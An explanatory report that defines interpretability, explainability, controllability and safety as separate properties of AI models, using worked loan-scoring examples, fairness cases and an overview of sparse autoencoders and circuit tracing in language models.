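# Interpretability, explainability, controllability and safety as separate properties of AI models

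## What do the four words mean?

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is interpretable to the extent that a person can understand its computation by inspecting its weights, features and structure. It is explainable to the extent that someone can account for its outputs to a given audience, typically with methods that don't require examining the model's internals. It is controllable to the extent that its developers can produce only the behaviour they choose, chiefly by choosing the training data. It is safe to the extent that it causes no unacceptable harm when it interacts with given users, tools and surroundings. Published definitions vary, and some conflict with these. For example, *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) uses "explainability" only for the link between a model and the established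 knowledge of a scientific field.

Each of the four properties concerns a different part of the process of building and using a model, so it helps to describe that process first.

### From training data to a model in use

A model is a function: it takes an input and returns an output. Imagine a lender that wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan. Its records of past loans are the training data, D. The lender picks a form for the function, say

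score = θ₀ + θ₁ × income + θ₂ × missed payments,

and a training procedure, A, which searches for the values of θ₀, θ₁ and θ₂ that fit the records best. Those numbers are the model's weights, written θ for short. Suppose the search ends at 40, 0.5 and −12, with income in thousands. An applicant who earns 60 and has missed two payments then scores 40 + 30 − 24 = 46. In symbols, θ = A(D), and the weights together with the chosen form define the function f.

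Large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, come about in the same way, with billions of weights in place of three. The input is a stretch of text and the output is a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs f again, and so a reply builds up. The usual training procedure is gradient descent. It measures the model's error on some examples, L(θ), and then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error:

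θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

where η is a small step size. The first round of this, pre-training, runs through billions or trillions of examples. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

The next stage is fine-tuning, in which developers train an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a collection of radiological images or of model answers to users' questions. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which they reward some of the model's outputs and penalise others, so they choose the ratings as well as the texts. Most of the effort to shape a language model's conduct falls in this late stage, which *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and Mayrink Verdun, 2026) puts at the final 1% of the training text.

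Gambhir and colleagues take it as an axiom that machine-learned models differ from classical ones, such as Newton's laws, only in size. Size matters a good deal to anyone trying to read them, though. A neural network passes its input through layers, and each layer computes intermediate numbers called activations. In the smallest case

h = σ(W₁x) and y = W₂h,

where x is the input, y the output, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, σ is a simple fixed function and h holds the activations. The weights stay the same from one input to the next. The activations are new for every input and vanish afterwards, which is why Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, do not count them as part of the model at all.

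A feature is an internal pattern of activations that stands for something recognisable, such as the colour blue or words of praise. Statisticians also use "feature" for the quantities fed into a model, such as an applicant's income, but those are called "inputs" here. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts a pattern as a feature only if strengthening or suppressing it also changes the behaviour that goes with the concept. Single neurons, the units of a layer, make poor features because many respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for patterns spread across many neurons. Often they look for a direction φ among the activations. The product φ·h(x), where h(x) is the activations for input x, then measures how strongly the feature is present.

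Users rarely interact with f on its own. GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. Sun and colleagues define the model as the trained weights plus the architecture that specifies how to apply them, and the system as the model plus an interface and everything else. Under their definition, the model includes any small add-on set of weights from fine-tuning, but not the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), a database that the system searches at run time, or the setting for how randomly the system picks the next token. Filters that screen inputs or outputs are a borderline case because some contain trained weights of their own.

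The deployment context, E, is wider than the system. It includes the safeguards and permissions, but also the users and surroundings. For the lender, E includes the score an applicant must reach, the clerk who may or may not have the power to overrule it, and the applicants themselves.

### Who can see what

Outsiders often get f without θ. With query-only, or black-box, access, they can only send inputs and observe outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this as typical of most third-party evaluations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) places black-box access at one end of a scale. Grey-box access, in the middle, adds a limited view of the internals, such as the exact probabilities behind each token. White-box access, at the other end, exposes the activations and the gradients (the quantities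 gradient descent uses to adjust the weights) and lets the evaluator fine-tune the model.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published θ, can run f, read the activations and train the model further, but may know almost nothing about D. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) uses the term "outside-the-box access" for the code, data, documentation and internal test results that would fill this gap. The difference between having a model's weights and having its history matters for the definitions, because a person who can test one of the four properties may lack the access to test another.

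### The four definitions in detail

Interpretability is about θ. The reader examines the weights and structure, using activations as evidence of what the weights do with particular inputs. One test, of what researchers call simulatability, is whether someone given the weights can predict the output on an input they have not seen. A more demanding test is whether the reader can identify which part of the model produces a behaviour, alter that part, and see the behaviour change as predicted. The lender's formula easily passes both tests because it subtracts 12 points for a missed payment, whoever the applicant is. It is easy to interpret mainly because of its form. Gambhir and colleagues point out that Newton's law of gravitation would be just as interpretable if the gravitational constant were 1.

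A model's outputs alone cannot show whether it is interpretable, because two models with identical outputs may compute them in very different ways, as Barez and colleagues note. Interpretability can also vary within a model. A researcher may be able to trace how a language model completes one sort of sentence and have no idea how it does arithmetic. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025) reports Zhou and Danks's view that interpretability is not intrinsic to a model but depends on the audience, such as engineers, users or the people a decision affects, each of whom has different goals.

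Explainability is about f and an audience. Suppose the lender's cut-off is 50 and the applicant who scored 46 asks why they were turned down. Someone without access to the weights can resubmit the form with one missed payment instead of two, get a score of 58, and tell the applicant that the second missed payment made the difference. This method is model-agnostic, meaning it would work on any model, because it uses only inputs and outputs. *Transparent AI* (2025), a white paper for industry, similarly describes explainable AI as supplementary techniques for making the outputs of complex models understandable to users. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes explainability techniques more narrowly, as ways to attribute behaviour to specific parts of the input, and warns that current tools are often unreliable.

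An explanation should therefore be faithful, meaning that it accurately describes what produced the output, and useful, meaning that the audience can do what they wanted with it. An income of 68 would also have brought the applicant up to 50, so "your income was too low" is as true as "you missed a second payment". Which one helps the applicant depends on what they can change or contest. A regulator who suspects discrimination has little use for either, and needs an account of thousands of refusals.

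Controllability is about getting from D to f. The developer names a target behaviour, prepares the data, runs the training procedure and compares the result with the target. Suppose the target is an assistant that answers medical questions in plain language. The developer fine-tunes it on plain-language medical answers, then tries it on medical questions that were not in the data. This tests for "the behaviour they choose". To test for "and only that", the developer also has to compare everything else the assistant does before and after fine-tuning, checking, for example, whether its legal answers have become vaguer or it now leaves out dosages. The second test is harder because nobody can list in advance everything that might have changed.

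The developer sets the target behaviour, and anyone who can query the model can check whether f meets it. To show that the training data caused the behaviour, someone has to train again with the same procedure and different data and see whether the behaviour goes away. These checks would be unnecessary if developers wrote the behaviour directly, as they do in ordinary software. With neural networks, in the words of Barez and colleagues, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Control therefore depends on how often and how widely the target behaviour appears, and a developer may have a lot of control over tone and very little over factual accuracy.

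Safety is a property of f together with E. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI agent running a power grid that does not register that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and burns it out. The same wrong output in a planning exercise would harm no one. Misuse likewise requires both a user who wants to do damage and a system that does not stop them. Sun and colleagues observe that a model may pass rigorous safety assessments, yet the system built on it may behave differently once developers have added other components. They cite a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court placed the fault with the developers rather than the underlying model because it found that the components they had added led the model to produce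 the material.

Someone must decide how much harm is unacceptable, so safety is judged by the people who answer for the harm or could suffer it. A direct test runs the model with the users, tools and permissions it will really have and records what goes wrong. This kind of test misses rare or catastrophic harms, so developers may also write a safety case, which Shah and colleagues define as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. Both methods judge the model only in a particular setting. With the same weights, the lender's model may be acceptable while a clerk reviews every refusal and unacceptable once refusals become automatic.

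### Three senses of control

Researchers and engineers use "control" for at least three activities, and they take place at different points on the path from D to E.

"Controllability" mainly means control through the choice of training data, and it has this sense when the word stands alone. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) describes an early example. In 2019, Keskar and colleagues trained a language model from scratch on text prefixed with markers for domain or style, so that placing a marker before new text would produce that style. This kind of control is stored in the model's weights. It requires labelled data and computing time, and it applies only to the model that was trained.

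Steering changes the activations while the model runs, without changing the weights, for instance by adding a multiple of a feature's direction φ to h. Some authors also call this controllability. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) measures how well simple changes to the activations can shift a model's output towards an emotion or a style. It finds that these shifts become possible only partway through pre-training, and at different stages even for similar concepts such as anger and sadness.

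The line between training and steering is not perfectly sharp, because a steering method can depend on how the model was trained. Castillo and colleagues trained a language model with a separate input channel that carries a description of the text to come. Users can steer the model through this channel at run time because the model learned to rely on it during pre-training. In their tests, this method had a stronger effect than prompts or changes to activations had on comparable open models, and it held up against adversarial attempts to steer the model back.

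Operator control is the ability of a person or another outside agent to intervene in a running system, take it over or stop it. *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, uses "controllability" in this sense. It concerns the system and its surroundings more than the model. It includes whether the operator can observe the system's state, at which points the operator can take control, and how long and disruptive the handover is. The specification treats controllability as a matter of degree, from no external control to direct control, and as something engineers can test. It also describes controllability as supporting safety, which makes them separate properties, since a stop button, for example, prevents harm only if someone presses it in time.

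## Can a model have one of the properties and lack the others?

Interpretability, explainability, controllability and safety have separate definitions, but they could still always occur together. To test whether they do, we can hold one part of the process fixed, vary another, and see which properties change. A loan model with three inputs is large enough for this test.

### A readable model that does harm

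Suppose a lender scores applicants with

f = 2 × income − 3 × debt + 1 × postcode

and approves anyone who scores above 0. "Postcode" is the lender's rating of the applicant's neighbourhood. The lender has rescaled all three inputs so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation (a typical distance) above it. Someone with an income of 1, a debt of 0.5 and a postcode of −1 scores 2 − 1.5 − 1 = −0.5, and the lender refuses the loan. In a neighbourhood rated +1, the same person would score 1.5 and get it.

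The formula is easy to read and just as easy to explain. Compared with the average applicant, this person gained 2 points for income and lost 1.5 for debt and 1 for postcode. Shapley values, a common method, average an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be introduced. For a formula of this kind, they give exactly these numbers.

The lender's formula may still do serious harm. *Active Fairness Instead of Unawareness* (2020) describes redlining, in which a seemingly innocuous input is so closely linked to a protected characteristic that using it has the same effect as using the characteristic itself. If postcode stands in for ethnicity in the lender's town, the formula disadvantages an ethnic group without containing any ethnic data. Whether it does so depends on the town, so nobody could discover it from the numbers 2, −3 and 1 alone.

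A medical case also shows that a model can be readable but unsafe. *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI* (Sankaran, 2024) describes a model that Caruana and colleagues built in 2015 to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that a hospital could admit high-risk patients and send the others home. The model predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma because the hospital had always treated them more aggressively, so fewer of them had died. The pattern was real, but acting on it would have put asthmatic patients at risk. Because the model was readable, the researchers could find the problem by examining which inputs mattered, and because it was editable, they could remove it. The model had been just as readable before they repaired it.

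### Two models that compute the same function

An ensemble of 1,000 decision trees can match the formula exactly if the lender records each input to one decimal place, between −3 and 3. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is debt above 0.3?", and ends at a number. The ensemble adds up the 1,000 numbers. With the inputs rounded, there are 61 × 61 × 61 = 226,981 possible applicants. The first 999 trees can have arbitrary questions and numbers. The last tree has a separate end point for every possible applicant, and the number there is whatever brings the total to f. Without rounding, no finite ensemble could match a sloping line everywhere, because a tree's output moves in steps.

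The ensemble and the formula now give every applicant the same score. With the same settings (including the reference group and random seed), a model-agnostic method sends both models the same queries and gets the same answers, so it must return the same explanation. But a person can work out the formula's score in their head, while the ensemble has hundreds of thousands of branches. Two models can therefore compute the same function f and differ in how interpretable they are.

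The argument does not extend to explanation methods that use the model's internal structure. Filom and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, constructed two decision trees that compute the same function of two inputs but split on them in a different order. Shapley values that depend only on the function are the same for both trees. A popular algorithm, path-dependent TreeSHAP, also uses the share of training cases that went down each branch, and for at least 27% of cases it ranks the two inputs in opposite orders for the two trees. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) gives another pair of equivalent trees, for which the algorithm reports that the same input raises one tree's output and lowers the other's. If "Shapley values" are reported without naming the algorithm, readers therefore can't tell whether the numbers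 describe the function or the tree that computes it.

An unreadable model can sometimes be converted into a readable one. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) describes a method that searches for the smallest single tree that gives the same output as an ensemble on every possible input. The method found such trees for many datasets of practical interest, so a lender could sometimes make its model more interpretable without changing any decisions. However, the search is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case. Even checking that a proposed tree matches the ensemble is NP-hard.

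A model's form can also affect how much work an exact explanation takes. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) studied questions such as "what is the smallest number of inputs that would have to change to reverse this decision?" A computer can answer this quickly for a single linear formula or a single tree. For ensembles the problem is NP-hard, even when they combine only two linear formulas, although ensembles of a few trees remain manageable. The difference is trivial with three inputs, but with several hundred, someone who has the weights may get an exact answer from a simple model and only an approximation from an ensemble. Bassan and colleagues call a model interpretable when explanations of it take little computation, which merges interpretability with explainability.

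*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) defines a model as completely interpretable to a person if that person's reasoning reaches the same result as the model on every input. A loan officer who knows the formula would always agree with the ensemble, so under this definition the ensemble is interpretable to that officer. But the officer did not learn the formula by reading the trees. An analyst who had never seen the formula could recover it by running a handful of test applicants through the ensemble and fitting a line to the scores, which is an explanation from the outside. The definition of interpretability used here requires the understanding to come from inspecting the model, so the two models still differ in interpretability.

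A model that looks simple is not always readable. *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* points out that a nonlinear model with a single parameter can trace anything from a straight line to the outline of an elephant. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced the explanation method LIME, notes that users can't be expected to follow a linear model in which thousands of inputs matter, even if they can inspect every weight.

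### What other data would have produced

Suppose the lender, worried about postcode, deletes that column from its records and refits the model to its past scores. Suppose also that people with a given income have an average postcode of 0.5 × income, and that debt is unrelated to both. The best fit then replaces the missing postcode with its expected value:

2 × income − 3 × debt + 0.5 × income = 2.5 × income − 3 × debt.

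The applicant who scored −0.5 now scores 1 and gets the loan, but the result for whole neighbourhoods is less encouraging. If the link also holds in the other direction, people in areas rated +1 have an average income of 0.5, and people in areas rated −1 have an average income of −0.5. Under the old formula, their average scores were 4 points apart, with 2 points due to income and 2 to postcode itself. After the deletion, they are 2.5 points apart. If the lender had kept the data and set the postcode weight to 0 by hand, the gap would have been 2. The income weight therefore still includes a quarter of postcode's original effect.

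Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, gives the general rule. In a linear model with one remaining input x, leaving out an input s with weight β changes the weight of x by

β × Cov(x, s) / Var(x),

where Cov(x, s) measures how far the two inputs vary together and Var(x) how far x varies on its own. In the loan example this is 1 × 0.5. Collecting more records does not shrink it. Žliobaitė illustrates the rule with an invented society in which salary is 1000, plus 100 for each year of education, minus 500 for immigrants. A model fitted to ten people without the ethnicity column comes out as 602 + 128 × education. It underpays people with little education, and most of those are immigrants. Žliobaitė's remedy sounds paradoxical: train with the sensitive column, then replace its term with a constant. For the lender, that would give 2 × income − 3 × debt plus a constant, without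 the inflated income weight.

*A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) reports an experiment in which researchers trained several kinds of model on Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income, with and without the gender column. Accuracy and the disparity between men and women stayed almost the same, probably because the models could reconstruct gender from the other columns.

These results are relevant to controllability because they describe models that the lender would have got from other data. The original formula does not contain that information. A programmer might have typed 2, −3 and 1 straight into the software, and then changing the lender's records would not change the model. The typed-in model and the fitted one have the same weights and are equally readable. They differ only in that the fitted model came from a training procedure, which can produce different weights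 from different data.

### The same model in a different setting

Safety can change while the function, the weights and the training history stay the same. If the lender only runs the formula on ten-year-old applications to study its past decisions, nobody loses a loan. If it instead uses low scores to decide who gets free debt advice, people in poor postcodes become more likely to get help.

Žliobaitė gives a similar example about hiring. An algorithm ranks every candidate of one nationality above every candidate of another, but the employer has room to interview them all, so the decisions show no discrimination. The next round may have fewer places. Žliobaitė concludes that researchers should examine the ranking mechanism as well as the decisions, because the algorithm is biased even when everyone is interviewed. The harm depends on how many people the employer can interview, so an employer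 who checks only for harm may miss the bias until that number falls.

### The twelve pairs

Four properties make twelve ordered pairs, and for each pair we can ask whether a model with the first property must also have the second. A single model that has the first but lacks the second is enough to answer no. Some of the cases below use an extreme model that Gambhir and colleagues discuss, a look-up table that stores an output for each input in its data. The table fits those data perfectly, and the only explanation for any output is that it is the value stored for that input.

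| If a model is… | must it be… | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| interpretable | explainable? | Roughly yes. Anyone who can read a formula can derive an explanation from it, though a lay audience may not follow it. |
| interpretable | controllable? | No. The lender can read the postcode weight, but deleting the column shifts part of its effect to income. |
| interpretable | safe? | No. The pneumonia model was readable and would have endangered people with asthma. |
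| explainable | interpretable? | No. The ensemble has the same explanations as the formula, but its trees are unreadable. |
| explainable | controllable? | No. "Your postcode cost you 1 point" is equally true of the fitted formula and the typed-in one. |
| explainable | safe? | No. An applicant who gets an accurate explanation still has no loan. |
| controllable | interpretable? | No. A developer could fit the ensemble to any chosen scores for the 226,981 possible applicants and still be unable to read it. |
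| controllable | explainable? | No. A look-up table of arbitrary scores returns exactly what the developer stored, for no further reason. |
| controllable | safe? | No. A lender that wants to exclude an ethnic group can choose data that produce this result. |
| safe | interpretable? | No. The ensemble harms nobody while it only scores old applications. |
| safe | explainable? | No. An arbitrary look-up table is harmless if it only decides which of two identical forms an applicant fills in. |
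| safe | controllable? | No. A model that changes unpredictably with each retraining harms nobody if nobody acts on its outputs. |

A "no" here means only that one property doesn't guarantee another. One property may still make another more likely, and Gambhir and colleagues stress that interpretability and explainability are correlated. The last three cases are easy ones because the models are safe only in settings where their outputs hardly matter. If real loans depended on the ensemble, it might still be safe, but the lender could have trouble showing this without being able to interpret the model.

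### Does explaining a model mean interpreting it first?

Gambhir and colleagues would dispute the claim that the ensemble is explainable but not interpretable. They define interpretability as the ability to understand or approximate a model's inner workings and how it reaches its output. They use "explainability" to mean linking such an interpretation to existing scientific knowledge. This requires an interpretation to begin with, so they conclude that "explainable-but-not-interpretable models do not exist".

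Gambhir and colleagues reach this conclusion by sorting models into four quadrants, according to whether they are interpretable and whether they are explainable. Newtonian gravity and shallow decision trees are both. The formulas that astronomers fit to clumps of dark matter are only interpretable, because astronomers know how each parameter changes the curve but not why the curve has that shape. Commercial language models are neither, because users have no access to their workings. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is also placed in the "neither" quadrant. This placement is awkward because, although AlphaFold is extremely hard to interpret, its design draws on the known biological fact that parts of a protein that lie close together tend to have correlated histories of mutation. Gambhir and colleagues reply that anyone who can point to this mechanism has already interpreted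 part of the model.

The fourth quadrant, explainable but not interpretable, is empty largely because of how they use the two words. They count LIME and Shapley values as tools of interpretability, so someone who sends a model inputs and studies its outputs is already interpreting it. They apply this reasoning to surrogates, which are fast models trained to imitate slow physics simulations. A surrogate's inner workings may remain opaque, but physicists can test how it responds to noise and extreme cases, and that partial understanding lets them explain it. By the same reasoning, the ensemble becomes partly interpretable as soon as someone has queried it. Their claim then means that people must learn something about a model before they can connect it with what they already know. That is true, but it doesn't remove the difference between the formula and the ensemble.

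Everyday language nevertheless supports how Gambhir and colleagues use the word "explainable". *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence* (2020) treats interpretability as a fixed property of a model and explainability as a property of a single prediction, but it acknowledges that, outside AI, people expect explainers to understand what they explain. The loan formula shows why this expectation is reasonable. Anyone can see that postcode has a weight of 1, but the weight might reflect local unemployment or the prejudice of earlier loan officers. In Gambhir and colleagues' terms, the formula is interpretable but not yet explainable. A court deciding whether it discriminates would need to know what the weight reflects.

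### Is every model explainable?

*What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) puts the two steps in the opposite order. It discusses an 18-layer neural network that classifies mammograms by breast density. Someone could deduce the classification of an image from a list of all the network's weights and the image's pixel values. In the philosophy of science, a deduction of this kind is an explanation. More layers would make it harder to understand, but it would still be an explanation. Interpretation comes afterwards, and turns this explanation into one that people find easier to understand.

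On this view, the ensemble's 1,000 trees already explain its scores. Model-agnostic methods lead to a similar result because they accept any function. But if every model is explainable, calling a model "explainable" gives a buyer or regulator no information.

The objection is right about the word on its own, so we need to state a standard that an explanation has to meet. *Why Should I Trust You?* requires a method that works on any model, but it also requires each explanation to be understandable and accurate near the input in question. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) sets a minimum for both intelligibility and faithfulness, because an explanation can be high in one and low in the other. For example, a complete list of the ensemble's branches is perfectly faithful but useless to an applicant. The US standards agency, NIST (2021), likewise distinguishes between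 giving an explanation and giving one that is accurate and meaningful to the user.

Once a standard is set, the word "explainable" can distinguish between models again. Suppose an applicant must be able to use a short explanation, such as "each unit of debt lowers the score by 3 points", to predict the score they would get with different figures. The formula and the ensemble both meet this standard. A look-up table of arbitrary scores fails, because knowing one entry doesn't help the applicant predict another. Under this standard, whether a model is explainable depends on its function and its audience, so if two models have the same function, either both are explainable to a given audience or neither is.

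That result depends on what "faithful" means. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines faithfulness as accuracy about a model's behaviour on a particular input. NIST requires an explanation to correctly reflect the process that generated the output. "Income added 2 points" describes a step in the formula's calculation, but no step in the ensemble's calculation adds 2 points for income. The sentence is therefore faithful to both models' behaviour, but only to the formula's process. Under NIST's stricter standard, explainability depends partly on the model's internals, so it can't be checked with queries alone.

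Researchers disagree about what makes a model explainable. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) describes one school which holds that only models designed to be explained can be explained, and another which holds that people can explain any black box after the fact. It adds that many designs from the first school later turned out to give unfaithful explanations, so designing a model to be explained does not guarantee that its explanations are faithful. There are also many competing formal measures of faithfulness, and the choice of measure determines what counts as explainable. A sensible choice depends on what the explanation is for. An applicant who wants to know what to change before reapplying needs an accurate account of the model's behaviour, while an engineer who has to repair the ensemble needs to know which trees produced the score.

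## What can be learned by inspecting a model's weights and features?

In a small model, inspection can reveal the whole computation. The lender's formula has only three weights, and anyone who reads them knows what the software will do with every applicant. In a large language model, researchers can identify individual features and trace parts of particular computations, but nobody can read the whole model.

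### Models small enough to read

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, an article by the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, distinguishes three things people may mean when they call a model transparent: simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency.

Lipton's version of simulatability, the test introduced earlier, requires that a person can work through every calculation in reasonable time. This could apply to the whole model or to a single prediction, and some large models need only a few steps per prediction. The last tree in the lender's ensemble has 226,981 end points, but a well-balanced tree of that size needs only 18 yes-or-no questions to reach any of them. A clerk could check one applicant's path in a few minutes without understanding the tree as a whole. Lipton concludes that no type of model is inherently readable. A linear model with a great many inputs, or a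 very deep decision tree, may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

Decomposability means that each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. For example, the US credit-scoring company FICO says in a technical report that it trains its credit models with logistic regression, a linear formula whose result is converted into a probability, partly because it is interpretable. The inputs include the applicant's debt ratio and number of late payments, so each weight applies to something a person can recognise. The same formula, however short, would no longer be decomposable if its inputs were anonymous or heavily processed.

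Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a single best solution, even on datasets they haven't seen. They have no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks. As this report uses the terms, algorithmic transparency is closer to controllability than to interpretability because it concerns how the data determine the weights.

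### What a readable weight means

A weight in a fitted model describes an association in the training data, given the other inputs. In Lipton's example, the weight for flu vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes inputs such as old age. Suppose 800 of 1,000 old people and 200 of 1,000 young people are vaccinated, and vaccination cuts the risk of flu from 20% to 10% among the old and from 4% to 2% among the young. The vaccinated then have 80 + 4 = 84 cases per 1,000, and the unvaccinated have 40 + 32 = 72. A model without an input for age will give vaccination a weight that raises the predicted risk, although the vaccine halves the actual risk in both groups.

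Inspecting the pneumonia model described earlier revealed a pattern of this kind. In the model, asthma appeared to lower the risk of death, although it makes pneumonia more dangerous. Suppose that 15% of asthmatic patients would die under ordinary care but only 5% under intensive care, while 10% of other patients die. If the hospital gives every asthmatic patient intensive care, its records will show a death rate of 5% for asthmatic patients and 10% for the others, and a model that fits those records well has to rate asthma as protective. To decide whom to send home, the hospital needs the 15% figure, which its records don't contain. Using the model for that decision would also deprive asthmatic patients of the intensive care that had made its predictions accurate.

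Inspection therefore revealed the odd sign but not the reason for it. The reason came from knowledge of how hospitals treat such patients, and Lipton qualifies it with the word "presumably". Credit scoring has a similar problem. Borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending exactly as before. The weight on that input correctly shows how their score will change, but they are no more able to repay.

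### Why large networks resist reading

Most current language models are transformers. At each position in the text, a transformer keeps a list of activations that works as a running total, called the residual stream. Every layer has two parts that add to it. Attention heads bring in information from other positions, and a feed-forward block transforms the numbers at a single position. Leaving out some rescaling steps,

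h_new = h_old + attention(h_old) + feed-forward(h_old + attention(h_old)).

The final activations are therefore the starting values plus everything the layers have added. Researchers can examine each contribution separately, but it is difficult to work out what the numbers represent.

Inspecting single neurons is little help because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic only if changing its activation also affects the behaviour associated with each concept, so switching off such a neuron would disturb all of those behaviours.

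The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions to hold them. Imagine a layer with two neurons and three features, whose directions point 120 degrees apart:

φ₁ = (1, 0), φ₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), φ₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

The first neuron takes part in all three features. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the activations are h = (1, 0), and the products φ·h are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Treating negative values as "absent" gives the right answer. But if all three features are present with equal strength, they cancel out to h = (0, 0) and the information is lost. Packing features together like this works only if few of them are present at once. That is plausible for language, since most topics are absent from most sentences. Thousands of neurons leave room for a very large number of directions that barely interfere with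 one another.

Superposition has not been established in large language models. Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons for every feature. Some features also appear to be curved or spread over several dimensions, so a search for single directions will miss or distort them.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that researchers train to break a model's activations into features. They choose one location in the model, such as the output of a middle layer, run a large body of text through the model and record the activations h. An encoder converts each h into a longer list,

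z = σ(W_in h + b_in),

where σ sets negative numbers to zero. The list z has one entry for each candidate feature and is often four to eight times as long as h. A decoder then rebuilds the activations from it:

ĥ = W_out z.

Each column of W_out is the direction of one candidate feature. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to make this quantity small:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …).

The first term measures how much the rebuilt activations differ from the originals. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages using many features at once. Researchers usually fix the length of the decoder's columns at 1, because otherwise training could avoid the penalty by making every entry of z tiny and the columns correspondingly long.

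Suppose an autoencoder for the two-neuron layer has found the three directions. For h = (1, 0), the list z = (1, 0, 0) rebuilds the activations perfectly. So does (2, 1, 1), because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. The penalty is λ for the first list and 4λ for the second, so training favours the first, which uses a single feature.

The penalty also shrinks feature strengths below their true values. With one active feature of true strength 1, training minimises (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. If λ is 0.1, the autoencoder assigns the feature a strength of 0.95. A popular variant avoids this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest entries, with k commonly between 32 and 150.

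A sparse autoencoder trained on a model's activations produces a set of unlabeled directions, or features. To label one, researchers collect the passages in which it is most active and ask a person or, more often, a language model what those passages have in common. Researchers have extracted millions of features with these autoencoders, many of them far more specific than single neurons. Gao and colleagues have trained them on activations from GPT-4.

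The resulting dictionary depends partly on how researchers trained the autoencoder. Barez and colleagues report that 10–50% of the entries in a poorly tuned dictionary may never or almost never activate. In a larger dictionary, a single feature for the word "bank" may split into "investment bank" and "river bank", or into entries that respond to the word in any context. A specific feature can also absorb part of a general one, so that a feature for "starts with S" fails to activate on "short" because a separate feature for "short" activates instead. A detector based on the general feature would then produce false negatives. Often fewer than half of the features stay the same when researchers repeat the training with a different random seed.

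The usual tests may not distinguish a good dictionary from a bad one. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Korznikov and colleagues that random baseline autoencoders scored as well as fully trained ones on two common kinds of test. A dictionary is best treated as one of several workable descriptions of the activations.

### From features to circuits

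Researchers look for circuits to explain how a model gets from one feature to the next, which a list of features does not show. A circuit is a part of the network, made up of components or features and the connections between them, that produces a particular behaviour.

One of the best-understood circuits continues repeated sequences. Given the text A B C A B, a model should predict C. In a small transformer with two layers and no feed-forward blocks, two attention heads do this together. The first adds information about each token to the position after it, so the position holding C also contains information about B. When the model reaches the second B, the other head, called an induction head, finds that position and retrieves C. Removing induction heads from such a network impairs its ability to pick up patterns from its input. The mechanism is more complicated in larger models, but the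 principle is the same.

Researchers found that circuit largely by studying individual heads. Circuit tracing, which Ameisen and colleagues introduced in 2025, is more automated and works on features. It starts with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. A transcoder learns to compute a feed-forward block's output from its input using a sparse set of features, whereas an autoencoder reconstructs activations from themselves. In the cross-layer version, a feature in one layer can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones.

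The researchers then build a replacement model by substituting the transcoder for every feed-forward block. To study a prompt, they run the original model on it and record its attention patterns and how it rescales its activations. They hold these fixed in the replacement model and correct for the transcoder's error at each layer, so that the replacement reproduces the original's activations exactly on that prompt.

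Holding those quantities fixed also makes the influence of one feature on another easy to calculate. It equals the earlier feature's strength multiplied by the amount each unit of that strength adds to the later feature's input. If the earlier feature has a strength of 3 and each unit adds 0.4, its influence is 1.2. Calculating the influence for every pair of connected features gives a graph of connections from the words of the prompt to the predicted token. The graph usually has far too many connections to read, so researchers prune the weak ones, group similar features and label what remains.

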